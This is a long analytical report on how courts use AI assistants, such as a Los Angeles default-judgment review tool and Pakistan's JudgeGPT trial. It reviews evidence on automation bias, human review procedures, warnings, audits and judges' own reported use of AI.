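Each year the court's staff check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases. The claimants in the study were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A file is about 55 pages long, and the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on it. In that time they have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, including whether the company sued within four years of the last payment and whether it can prove that it owns the debt.

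The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. A lawyer on the team trained law students to apply detailed guidelines. Three students checked each file independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment, for example because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing. In 10%, it should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, it should have required the company to correct its papers first.

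If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have thrown out. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects of this most serious kind. The students spent an average of 14 minutes on each file, while the court's review takes four, so the audit is stronger evidence about the attorneys' workload than about their skill. The software should therefore be compared with the court's current review, because a court that compares it with a careful reader may reject it for mistakes that the four-minute review makes more often.

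### Quotes first, text second

Many tools write a text and then attach page references to it. The Los Angeles assistant works in the opposite order:

1. Software converts the scans into text and splits the file by page, so that tables and headings stay with their contents.
2. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
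4. An ordinary program looks for each quote in the original filing. It discards any that it cannot find and replaces the rest with the exact wording of the file.
5. The model receives only the surviving quotes. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and adds a short explanation, with links to the highlighted passages.

The fourth step should catch invented quotes, but the model can still misread a genuine quote, and the retrieval step can still miss a page. The checklist gives some protection against omissions because the law specifies what every file must contain. If the assistant finds no proof of the last payment, for example, it flags the requirement so that a person can look for the proof.

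The oven report had a similar flag, "no written notice found, claim may fail". A judge who takes this as a finding will dismiss the bakery's claim, but one who takes it as an instruction to search for a notice may well reach page 212.

### What the students caught and missed

In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Everyone had the same checklist and files, and each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The website marked any unfinished item as satisfied.

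Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. They took about 37 seconds instead of 49 for each of the seven requirements.

In the table below, the three accuracy columns show the share of correct answers, and the last two columns show the study's detection rates as counts.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Together | Defects caught, students alone | Defects caught, together |
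| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last payment date and time limit | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance of the debt | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Ownership of the debt | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | No defects | No defects |
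| Amount requested matches the claim | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Accuracy improved most on the last payment date, mostly because students made fewer wrong rejections. Of the 172 reviews in which the date was in order, students alone wrongly rejected about 42, and students with the assistant about 23. Missed defects fell only from three to one. Fewer wrong rejections save the court and the companies time, but an absent debtor mainly needs the reviewer to catch defects. Students alone missed three of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment altogether, and students with the assistant still missed two.

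Students with the assistant caught fewer defects on only one requirement, the debtor's address, and the difference was a single review, which is too little to show harm. Still, accuracy on that requirement rose from 0.85 to 0.92, so a court that looked only at accuracy would not notice if its staff began to miss more defects. The rise from 11 to 17 on the amount requested is also limited evidence. According to the researchers, it reflects only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones.

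When the assistant was wrong, students who used it caught most of its errors, but students without it tended to do slightly better on those items. This over-reliance affected few cases but appeared across the requirements.

The students also introduced errors, as the review formula predicts. By the rates in the table, the assistant alone would have given about 104 wrong answers out of 1,428, and the students who used it gave about 90. Since they corrected more than half of its errors, nearly 40 of those 90 must have been on points the assistant had right. They did worse than the assistant alone would have on whether the amount requested matched the claim.

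The results may understate how much the assistant could help the court. The students had more than twice the court's usual time and an explicit checklist, which the court's staff don't have in that form, so even those without the assistant rejected more bad claims than the court had. On the other hand, the students were new to the work, and a single session can't show whether people stop opening the quotes after six months. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones would presumably make fewer errors. The researchers and the court are planning a year-long study.

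It is less clear whether the findings apply to contested cases. A reviewer can check in seconds whether a sworn declaration contains the date of the last payment, but a quote isn't enough to decide whether an angry email satisfies clause 14. In a contested case, the opposing lawyer also already does some of the assistant's work. Using the checklist also means that someone has to rebuild part of the software whenever the court changes its practice. For example, several of the judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules.

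To test for racial and gender bias, the researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggest a particular race and gender. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups.

### Pointing into the file or replacing it

The quotes in the Los Angeles assistant direct reviewers back to the file, whereas reviewers can read a summary instead of the file. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, compared these two kinds of help. In their study, 206 students at nine US law schools read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some students had no AI help, and the others had a one-sentence summary, highlighting in the text, or both. The highlighting was a by-product of the summary, with darker shading on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

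Students without AI help took about 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took under 16 minutes, 30% less, and were just as accurate. The summary made no difference to speed or accuracy. Students who had both were faster than those with no help but slower than those with highlighting alone. None of the help changed how strong the students thought the plaintiff's case was, or how often they scrolled to the end of the document.

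The summaries probably failed because they contained so little. One question was where a company accepts legal documents, but the summary was a single sentence saying that the company had used misleading information to collect a debt. The students had to read the complaint anyway. A longer summary might have saved time, but students would have been more likely to answer from it without opening the complaint.

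The reason highlighting helped is less clear. Students with highlighting did no better than students without it on questions whose answers the software had highlighted, and they were not overconfident about their work. In a companion study with the same participants, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change the share of time readers spent on each part of a document. This is reassuring because highlighting could lead people to skip unmarked text.

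The experiment did not test bad highlighting, however. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two lawyers had both judged the AI summary ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. They collected the data in early 2022 and had not planned the speed comparisons in advance.

There are still good reasons to prefer software that highlights passages in the file. A highlight leaves the original words, the date and the neighbouring sentences in place, so the software can't turn "may have reached our sales team" into "reached". Checking is also quick, since the reader only has to read the marked passage. In Los Angeles, the clearest gains were on requirements where students had to search many pages for one fact, and the researchers suggest using AI where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

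The advantage of marking passages over summarizing them shrinks as the file grows. A student can read a whole complaint in a few minutes and will see the unmarked sentences too. A judge with 380 pages will probably jump from mark to mark, so an unmarked email on page 212 is almost as easy to miss as one left out of a summary.

Software that only points to passages also avoids recommending an outcome, and recommendations themselves affect decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, apart from any effect of the underlying prediction. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less harmful to judges because they bear less of the blame. This is roughly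 the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the software shields the person from blame. The finding also implies that the words "claim may fail" could influence a judge more than a plain link to clause 14 would.

### Judging before seeing the output

If seeing the software's answer distorts a judge's decision, the judge could answer first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with mock criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the defendant's probable guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each case, correctly in the first two but contradicting the witnesses in the last. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half judged it afterwards.

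In the case the AI got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its rating. The first group then saw the rating too and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 ended up with the AI's wrong verdict, while 67 settled on "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, showed much the same pattern.

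So a judge who first decides that the email was notice, and then reads a confident report that there was none, may become unsure. A judge's provisional view is more useful if the court records it and has a procedure for handling conflicts with the report. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party resolve any disagreement.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, worked out how a similar rule would perform. A person and an AI system answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Let *h* be the chance that each person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If their errors are independent, the rule gives the right answer with probability

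*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *h* = 80% and *a* = 90%, the total is 92.8%, which is better than either a person or the AI alone. If *a* rises to 99%, however, the total is 95.7%, which is worse than the AI alone.

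Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rule was almost 12 percentage points less accurate than the usual arrangement, because the second person often made the same mistake.

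That result is a problem for courts, which want human review mainly for the cases that the software gets wrong. The rule also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A panel of three judges could still use the rule for a narrow question, such as whether the bakery complained in writing by 8 March. A judge sitting alone would need a clerk as the second reader, and both would have to read the letters themselves.

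### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes users stop and think before they accept software's output, such as a compulsory question. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these steps reduced over-reliance on AI recommendations more than explanations of the recommendations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

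Evidence on longer documents is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and the rest did both or neither.

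People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. Ghosh and colleagues present this as the most effective prompt, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" questions, not over having no prompt. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, participants who examined the assumptions gave less accurate feedback than those who had no prompt. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, although people who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

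A question about assumptions, such as "What would have to be true of the file for this conclusion to hold?", could still suit the oven report, because it leads fairly directly to the letters from the first week of March. It would be better for a court to have a person write that question, because a model that has never received the email is more likely to generate one about the wording of clause 14.

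Courts could also require judges to accept or reject each AI suggestion individually. Most commercial writing tools let users accept all suggestions at once. The experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) instead had students accept or reject eight AI suggestions separately, and some also had to give a short written reason for each decision. A court that asks for reasons should require them whether the judge accepts or rejects a suggestion, so that neither choice is quicker.

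### Warnings about the tool's limits

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also required written warnings about the limits of risk scores. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who considered fifty past cases. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes, the warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and how confident participants felt, but not their bail decisions.

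Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Strong graphic warnings made people follow the advice less when Engel and Grgić-Hlača also gave them feedback and paid them for correct answers. But people then became less likely to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success with a simpler task. In their first experiment, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease, with advice from an AI system that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who knew nothing about the system's accuracy followed its wrong advice more often as the experiment went on. Those who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong stayed cautious throughout. In a later experiment, however, people who had a warning and AI advice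 made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The uninformed students had noticed that the system was unreliable and estimated its error rate at 22%, not far from the true 17%, but many of them followed its bad advice anyway. Knowing how often a tool is wrong doesn't help much in deciding which of its answers to doubt. A judge would probably get more from a specific warning, such as "the software could not read pages 208 to 214", than from a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

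A tool can also withhold the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. A judge could take a gap in a case report to mean that there is nothing to find, so the software should mark the issue "not assessed" instead of leaving it out.

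### Explanations and citations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that an explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong AI answer, even though it gives them something to examine. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared AI answers, some right and some wrong. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

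| Feature | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Clickable sources | Rose, but less | Fell |

Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception, and people who saw them relied less on wrong answers. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers, so a judge's confidence is a poor sign that a safeguard is working.

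The results for sources seem at odds with the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, in which people researched an AI's answer online and became more confident in it even when it was wrong. The results may differ because of what people checked. Readers can catch a wrong answer by checking a source that deals directly with the question, but not by confirming that references on side issues are accurate. The links in a case report should therefore lead to the passages that settle the disputed points. Judges also have to open the links, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely did.

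A link cannot support a statement that something is missing from the file. The software could instead list what it searched, for example "31 letters dated 1 to 8 March, two of them unreadable", so that the judge would know which two letters to open.

### Measures without a court trial

Courts could adopt several other measures now, although no published trial appears to have tested them on judges who use AI.

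**Planted errors.** A court that runs reliance drills can use them to estimate its judges' catch rate. If they catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, give or take about 15 points. The test should include sound reports too, because a judge who objects to everything will catch every error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment that compares AI recommendations with evidence shown without one, uses two measures that would suit such a test. Let *H* be the share of faulty reports that a judge rejects and *F* the share of sound reports that the judge rejects. The function *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

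*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The value *d*′ measures how well the judge tells faulty reports from sound ones, and *c* measures how reluctant the judge is to reject any report. One judge might reject 80% of faulty reports and 20% of sound ones, while another rejects 93% and 42%. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.7, so the second judge is no better at spotting errors and catches more of them only by rejecting more reports overall.

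**Sampling audits.** The Los Angeles audit, which took roughly 130 hours of reading, is a good example of what such a check can uncover. Suppose software leaves a decisive document out of 2% of its reports. An audit of 50 random cases has a 64% chance of including at least one such report, and an audit of 150 has a 95% chance. The auditors must read each file before they see the report, or they may miss the same documents as the judge. It is unknown whether courts with regular audits make fewer mistakes afterward.

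Software can record which pages a judge opens and for how long. In their experiment, Nielsen and colleagues recorded every second which part of the complaint was on the student's screen. A log could prove that nobody opened a page, but not that a judge who opened it read it. Judges could reasonably object to a ministry watching how they deliberate, so the court would have to control the records.

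**Caseload limits.** Reviewing 30,000 Los Angeles files a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours. At the auditors' pace of 14 minutes, it would take about 7,000 hours, so careful human review would need perhaps three more full-time staff. If the court adopts the assistant instead, it can use the time saved to check each case more carefully or to process more cases. A limit on cases per reviewer would protect the time for checking. Students in the trial had ten minutes per case, so the trial can't show how the assistant would work at the court's present pace. With only four minutes, reviewers might catch defects they would otherwise have no time to find, or they might accept the recommendations without opening the quotes.

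## Trials and records from working courts

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. In 2024 its courts had about 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested whether a language model could help. Their experiment, published in July 2026, is the first large one in a national court system, and it followed judges working on real cases. It provides much more evidence about how many cases the judges resolved than about how well they controlled the software.

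### JudgeGPT and the three groups

The researchers worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches 128,292 court decisions and 943 statutes by keyword and passes the ten best matches to the model. Footnotes in the answer link to the matching passages. The collection contains no case files, so a judge who wants a summary of the pleadings has to paste them in.

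The trial covered 1,559 volunteer judges, roughly half of the country's trial judges, in 118 courts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and a targeted course of six evening lectures, with homework, on summarising, drafting and checking the tool's answers against sources. The second got JudgeGPT and a generic course on technology and law, and the control group got only the generic course.

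| | JudgeGPT, targeted course | JudgeGPT, generic course | Generic course only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Nearly 60 | About 20 | No access |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | Over 200 | Fewer than 50 | No access |
| Judges who say they use generative AI at least weekly | About 68% | About 60% | 55% |

Judges given access to the AI without the targeted course used it little. More than half of the control judges also used generative AI every week, presumably ordinary chatbots, so the trial did not compare judges with AI to judges without it.

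Use of JudgeGPT fell even among the trained judges, from 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. Some judges may have moved to better tools, since GPT-4 is older than today's reasoning models, as The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out.

The random assignment was also more complicated than the table suggests. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), a plan the researchers filed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry in October 2024, shows that the first 979 judges to sign up all got the targeted course. Chance decided only whether they took it early in 2024 or that September. Both generic groups came from 580 judges who signed up later and rated their own research skills at about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the earlier judges. Among these later volunteers alone, weekly AI use was 8 percentage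 points higher with the targeted course than in the control group, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap in logins and prompts is probably too large for differences between early and late volunteers to explain.

### What judges asked for

On average, 40% of a judge's conversations with JudgeGPT included a general legal question, such as how long a party has to request a review. Judges asked it to improve their own text in 17% of conversations, to write something new in 15% and to find sources in 12%. In 8% they asked what the decision should be. Only 4% involved summarising a pasted document or answering questions about it, so the trial provides evidence mainly about legal research and drafting, and little about case preparation.

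The targeted course led participants to use the model more for improving and summarising text and less for general legal questions, where the lecturers had warned that it might invent an answer. The course presented summarising as low-risk. This is reasonable for invented content, but less so for omissions, which are more common than inventions in tests of case summaries.

In about a fifth of requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of their own work. One judge, for example, asked whether an accused person was entitled to bail in a smuggling case. In another fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted only the text, and the targeted course seems to have made such requests more common. A language model classified the requests using only the judges' side of each conversation.

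### From trained judges to district totals

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases for each district, but not for each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated each district's exposure, which is the number of its judges who took the targeted course in March and April 2024 divided by the number working there in 2023. They then fitted this equation to figures for 2021 to 2024:

cases resolved = β × exposure × (1 in 2024, otherwise 0) + district effect + year effect + controls.

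The district effect removes lasting differences between districts, such as a big city always resolving more cases than a small town. The year effect removes changes that affect the whole country. β then measures how much more, if at all, resolved cases rose in 2024 where more judges had taken the course.

The estimate of β was 9,239. In the median district a fifth of the judges had taken the course, so the gain was 0.2 × 9,239, or about 1,848 cases a year. That is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases. But a few very large districts raise that average, and half of the yearly totals were below 11,731.

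Random assignment only partly supports this result. It determined which of a district's early volunteers took the course first, but not how many judges volunteered. Districts with many keen judges might have improved without the course. The figures from before 2024 show no sign of this, but 2024 was an unusual year in which the number of cases closed nationally rose by half. Comparing districts with equal numbers of volunteers would make better use of the random assignment.

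The effect is also surprisingly large. It implies that each trained judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, a third more than usual. Yet all users together had only 60,389 conversations with JudgeGPT in 2024. Even if the 487 judges in the first course had accounted for all of them, that would be 124 conversations per judge, or roughly one for every four extra cases. The estimate could still be right, since a judge could reuse one good template in many cases, but part of the increase may have had another cause. The widely reported saving of $38.50 for every dollar spent depends on the same estimate and leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the tool.

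Two details of the analysis add to the uncertainty. An appendix table lists a maximum exposure of 48, although exposure is a share of judges and should not exceed 1. Mehmood and colleagues do not explain the figure. The trial's summary in the AEA RCT Registry mentioned case disposal rates, but the outcome list in the original plan did not, so the researchers appear to have chosen the district method later.

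The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the course. The first 487 judges received both, and the generic groups started in 2025, after the court figures end. Most of the gain in how much judges used the tool disappears without training. The Decoder reported this for the gains in general, but nobody has shown it for resolved cases.

### How much appeals reveal

Faster courts might make more mistakes, so the researchers also looked at appeals. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. At median exposure, the estimated drop was less than 0.2 per 1,000, which is close to zero. This is mildly reassuring, because a large increase in careless rulings would probably have led to more appeals.

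The trial could easily have missed a smaller rise in errors. Suppose the trained fifth of a district's judges decide a fifth of its cases and get one more case in 100 wrong. The district then has two more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. If one in 50 of the losing parties in those cases appeals, which is about the normal rate, the appeal rate rises by 0.04 per 1,000. The trial could not detect that change, because the estimate's standard error at this exposure is about 0.1. If half of those parties appeal, the rate rises by 1 per 1,000, which the trial would have detected.

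Appeals therefore work best as a warning when losing parties can recognise a mistake and afford to challenge it. The bakery's lawyer would probably appeal against a judgment that ignored the email, but an owner without a lawyer might not know that an appeal was possible. Defendants who never respond, like most of those in the Los Angeles debt cases, are even less likely to appeal.

The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to quality. If the extra resolved cases were easy, few people would contest them. Appeals in cases closed in December may also not appear until the following year. The Pakistani figures cover only appeals to other judges within the trial courts. It will take years to find out whether a High Court reverses more of these decisions, and a reversal shows only that the higher court disagreed.

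### Better writing without the file

The researchers also collected roughly 4,000 judgments that judges submitted through the courses. For 259 judges, they could compare writing from before and after. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read pairs of judgments by the same judge and picked the better one for clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It picked the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted course, against 42% in the control group. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a joint test of both groups with access to JudgeGPT can't rule out chance (*p* = 0.19). Length and readability hardly changed, and the researchers found no clear change in language about gender or religion.

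Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But neither the model nor the lawyers had the case files, so none of them could check a judgment against page 212. A clear, well-organised judgment that the bakery gave no notice would score well with all of them.

### What happened between the answer and the judgment

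Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how often JudgeGPT was wrong or how often judges noticed its errors. They also did not test whether judges with the tool ruled differently, for example by granting bail or finding for claimants more often. They told judges to verify the answers but did not report how many opened the footnotes.

The trial also doesn't show whether judges read less of each file. Judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as long on legal research and writing as judges without it, roughly 16 hours a week. If they also resolved a third more cases, the time they spent on this work fell from about 37 minutes per case to 27. They might have saved those ten minutes on typing, which would be a clear benefit, or on reading the evidence, and the output figures would look the same either way.

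### Judges and risk scores

Courts have a longer record with risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed studies of these scores in bail, sentencing and parole, mostly from the United States. It found frequent overrides and at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, though its search for studies was not exhaustive.

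Most of the tools calculate scores with fairly simple, older statistical formulas rather than modern machine learning. Their accuracy is often measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would have an AUC of 1. One review of six bail tools found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so judges often have good reason to disagree with a score.

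Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, with 1,891 cases. The judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors, in only some cases. They followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing it did not significantly change their error rates in identifying who would reoffend. Following it more closely would not have helped, because its recommendations were less accurate than the judges' unaided decisions and included cash bail too often.

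Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a Virginia sentencing tool from 2003 that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges often departed from its advice, and its influence declined over time. These departures did not always improve sentencing. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which may reflect bias.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict how a defendant will behave. So an override can be a sign that a judge is exercising real control or adding an error, as in the review formula.

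The effects may be more than modest in some courts. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found that the odds of detention or imprisonment with risk tools were 0.63 times the odds without them. In a court that had locked up half of its defendants, this would reduce the share to 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. More than half of the studies also had a serious risk of bias. Albright found that recommendations changed many borderline bail decisions, which suggests that the effect can be large in close cases even when the average effect is small.

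### Why summaries may be harder to resist than scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that this record should ease the fear that scores cause automation bias. But in many of the laboratory experiments, people accepted wrong output too readily. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because a judge who often overrides a score may still be bad at spotting its errors.

The difference between a score and a summary may matter more, though this is a hypothesis that no published study appears to have tested directly. A score is a single visible input, so a judge who distrusts it can put it aside and still have the file, the lawyers' arguments and an impression of the defendant. A summary, however, shapes what the judge knows about the case.

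Let *F* be the file, *r* a risk score and *S*(*F*) a summary of the file. With a score, the judge decides from *F* and *r*, and can ignore *r*. A judge who relies on the summary decides from *S*(*F*) alone. This is how the oven report failed the tracking test. With the email in the file (*F*₁) or without it (*F*₀),

*S*(*F*₁) = *S*(*F*₀),

and the judge has no basis for deciding the two cases differently. Neither skill nor independence can help unless the judge learns of the email in some other way.

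Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may have information that a scoring program lacks, such as whether a defendant showed remorse. This gives them a reason to override the score. Judges have less basis for rejecting a summary of a long file, because the software may have processed pages they never opened. Rejecting a summary also takes longer than rejecting a score, since the judge then has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Finally, judges regard the decision that a score addresses as their own, but many would gladly give up the work of summarizing a file.

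There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. In a contested case, opposing lawyers tell the judge what a summary leaves out, and a judge who has been misled once may go back to reading the file. Use of JudgeGPT fell, which does not suggest growing dependence, although that tool mostly did other work. Judges may also have learned to ignore scores because they were mediocre. In that case the quality of the tool would matter more than its type, and an excellent score could be as hard to resist as an excellent summary.

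An experiment could separate these explanations. Sitting judges would decide closed cases after receiving, at random, the file alone, the file with a wrong recommendation, or the file with a summary that omits one decisive document. The software would record which pages they opened. If the hypothesis is right, the faulty summary should change more outcomes than the wrong recommendation, mainly among judges who never open the missing document. If the summary changed 35% of outcomes and the recommendation 15%, about 70 independent decisions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Similar rates in the two groups would count against the hypothesis. A fourth group, given the faulty summary and the opposing lawyers' arguments, could show whether the parties correct the omission.

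Records from Pakistan could provide an earlier clue, because the researchers have both the chats and thousands of judgments. Where a judge pasted in a document and asked for a summary, the researchers could list the important facts that JudgeGPT left out and check whether the judgment left them out too. They would need to compare these judgments with ones written without AI, since judges also omit facts on their own. Courts that introduce summaries in stages could go further by running sampling audits before and after the change, with auditors who don't know which judges had the tool.

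## Judges' own accounts and rulings that went wrong

Federal judges in the United States say they use AI more for looking up law than for preparing case files. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a short survey emailed in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from a total of 1,738. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only about 22% did so daily or weekly. More of them had used the AI research tools in Westlaw, a legal database, than ChatGPT.

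The table shows some of the tasks that judges reported. The figures for summaries and timelines come from LawNext, a legal technology site.

| Task | Share of judges | Judges, out of 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents, such as searching them or asking questions about them | 15.5% | 17 |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% | 8 |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% | 6 |
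| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

These answers are less precise than the decimals suggest. Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting earlier that they used an AI tool, including three who used one every week. Jaitley and colleagues also group the tasks and report that 31.8% of judges use AI to review, search and analyse documents, but the group totals seem to count a judge once for every task ticked. For instance, the four drafting and editing tasks have 2, 8, 3 and 5 users, and the group total is their sum, 18. If each judge were counted only once, that total would mean that no judge used AI for more than one of the four tasks.

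Non-response is a bigger problem than the stated margin of error of nine percentage points. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply used AI, the share of users in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but nobody knows whether the survey overestimates or underestimates AI use. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, while others may have preferred not to reveal that they use it. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to support conclusions about appeal courts.

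About 40% of the judges also said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Some admitted that they didn't know what their staff did. A fifth of the judges formally banned staff from using AI, and about a quarter had no official policy.

Most American judges sit in state courts, which the survey did not cover. In a survey by Thomson Reuters (2025), which sells AI tools to courts, 17% of state court professionals said their court used generative AI.

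### Deciding before drafting

Interviews give a better idea of how judges who like AI try to keep control of it. In late 2025, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states for an hour each, according to *Judicial use of generative AI*, a summary from the National Center for State Courts. All 13 used AI, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose early adopters. All 13 also insisted that a judge must make the final decision.

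Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several judges treated the software like an intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. This is a sensible rule for legal questions, because a judge who knows the area will often recognise a wrong answer. It is harder to apply to a case file, because a judge who already knows what the file contains has little need for a summary. Some judges had stopped using AI for legal research because checking the results took as long as doing the work themselves.

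The interviewed judges who had tried drafting opinions with AI did so only after deciding the case independently. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes the routine of Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern University survey. He usually begins by giving the filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims for him to review. He may then ask it for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Like the interviewed judges, he decides the case before having AI draft a ruling, which he does only sometimes and only in areas of law he knows well.

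Deciding first keeps Rodriguez from being swayed by a draft, but the timeline comes before the decision and could still mislead him. If it left out the bakery's email of 4 March, a judge could decide independently but on the wrong facts, then ask for a draft that agreed with that decision. Rodriguez says that he does his own preparation and uses AI as "an extra set of eyes"; if so, his own reading of the file is the safeguard against such an omission.

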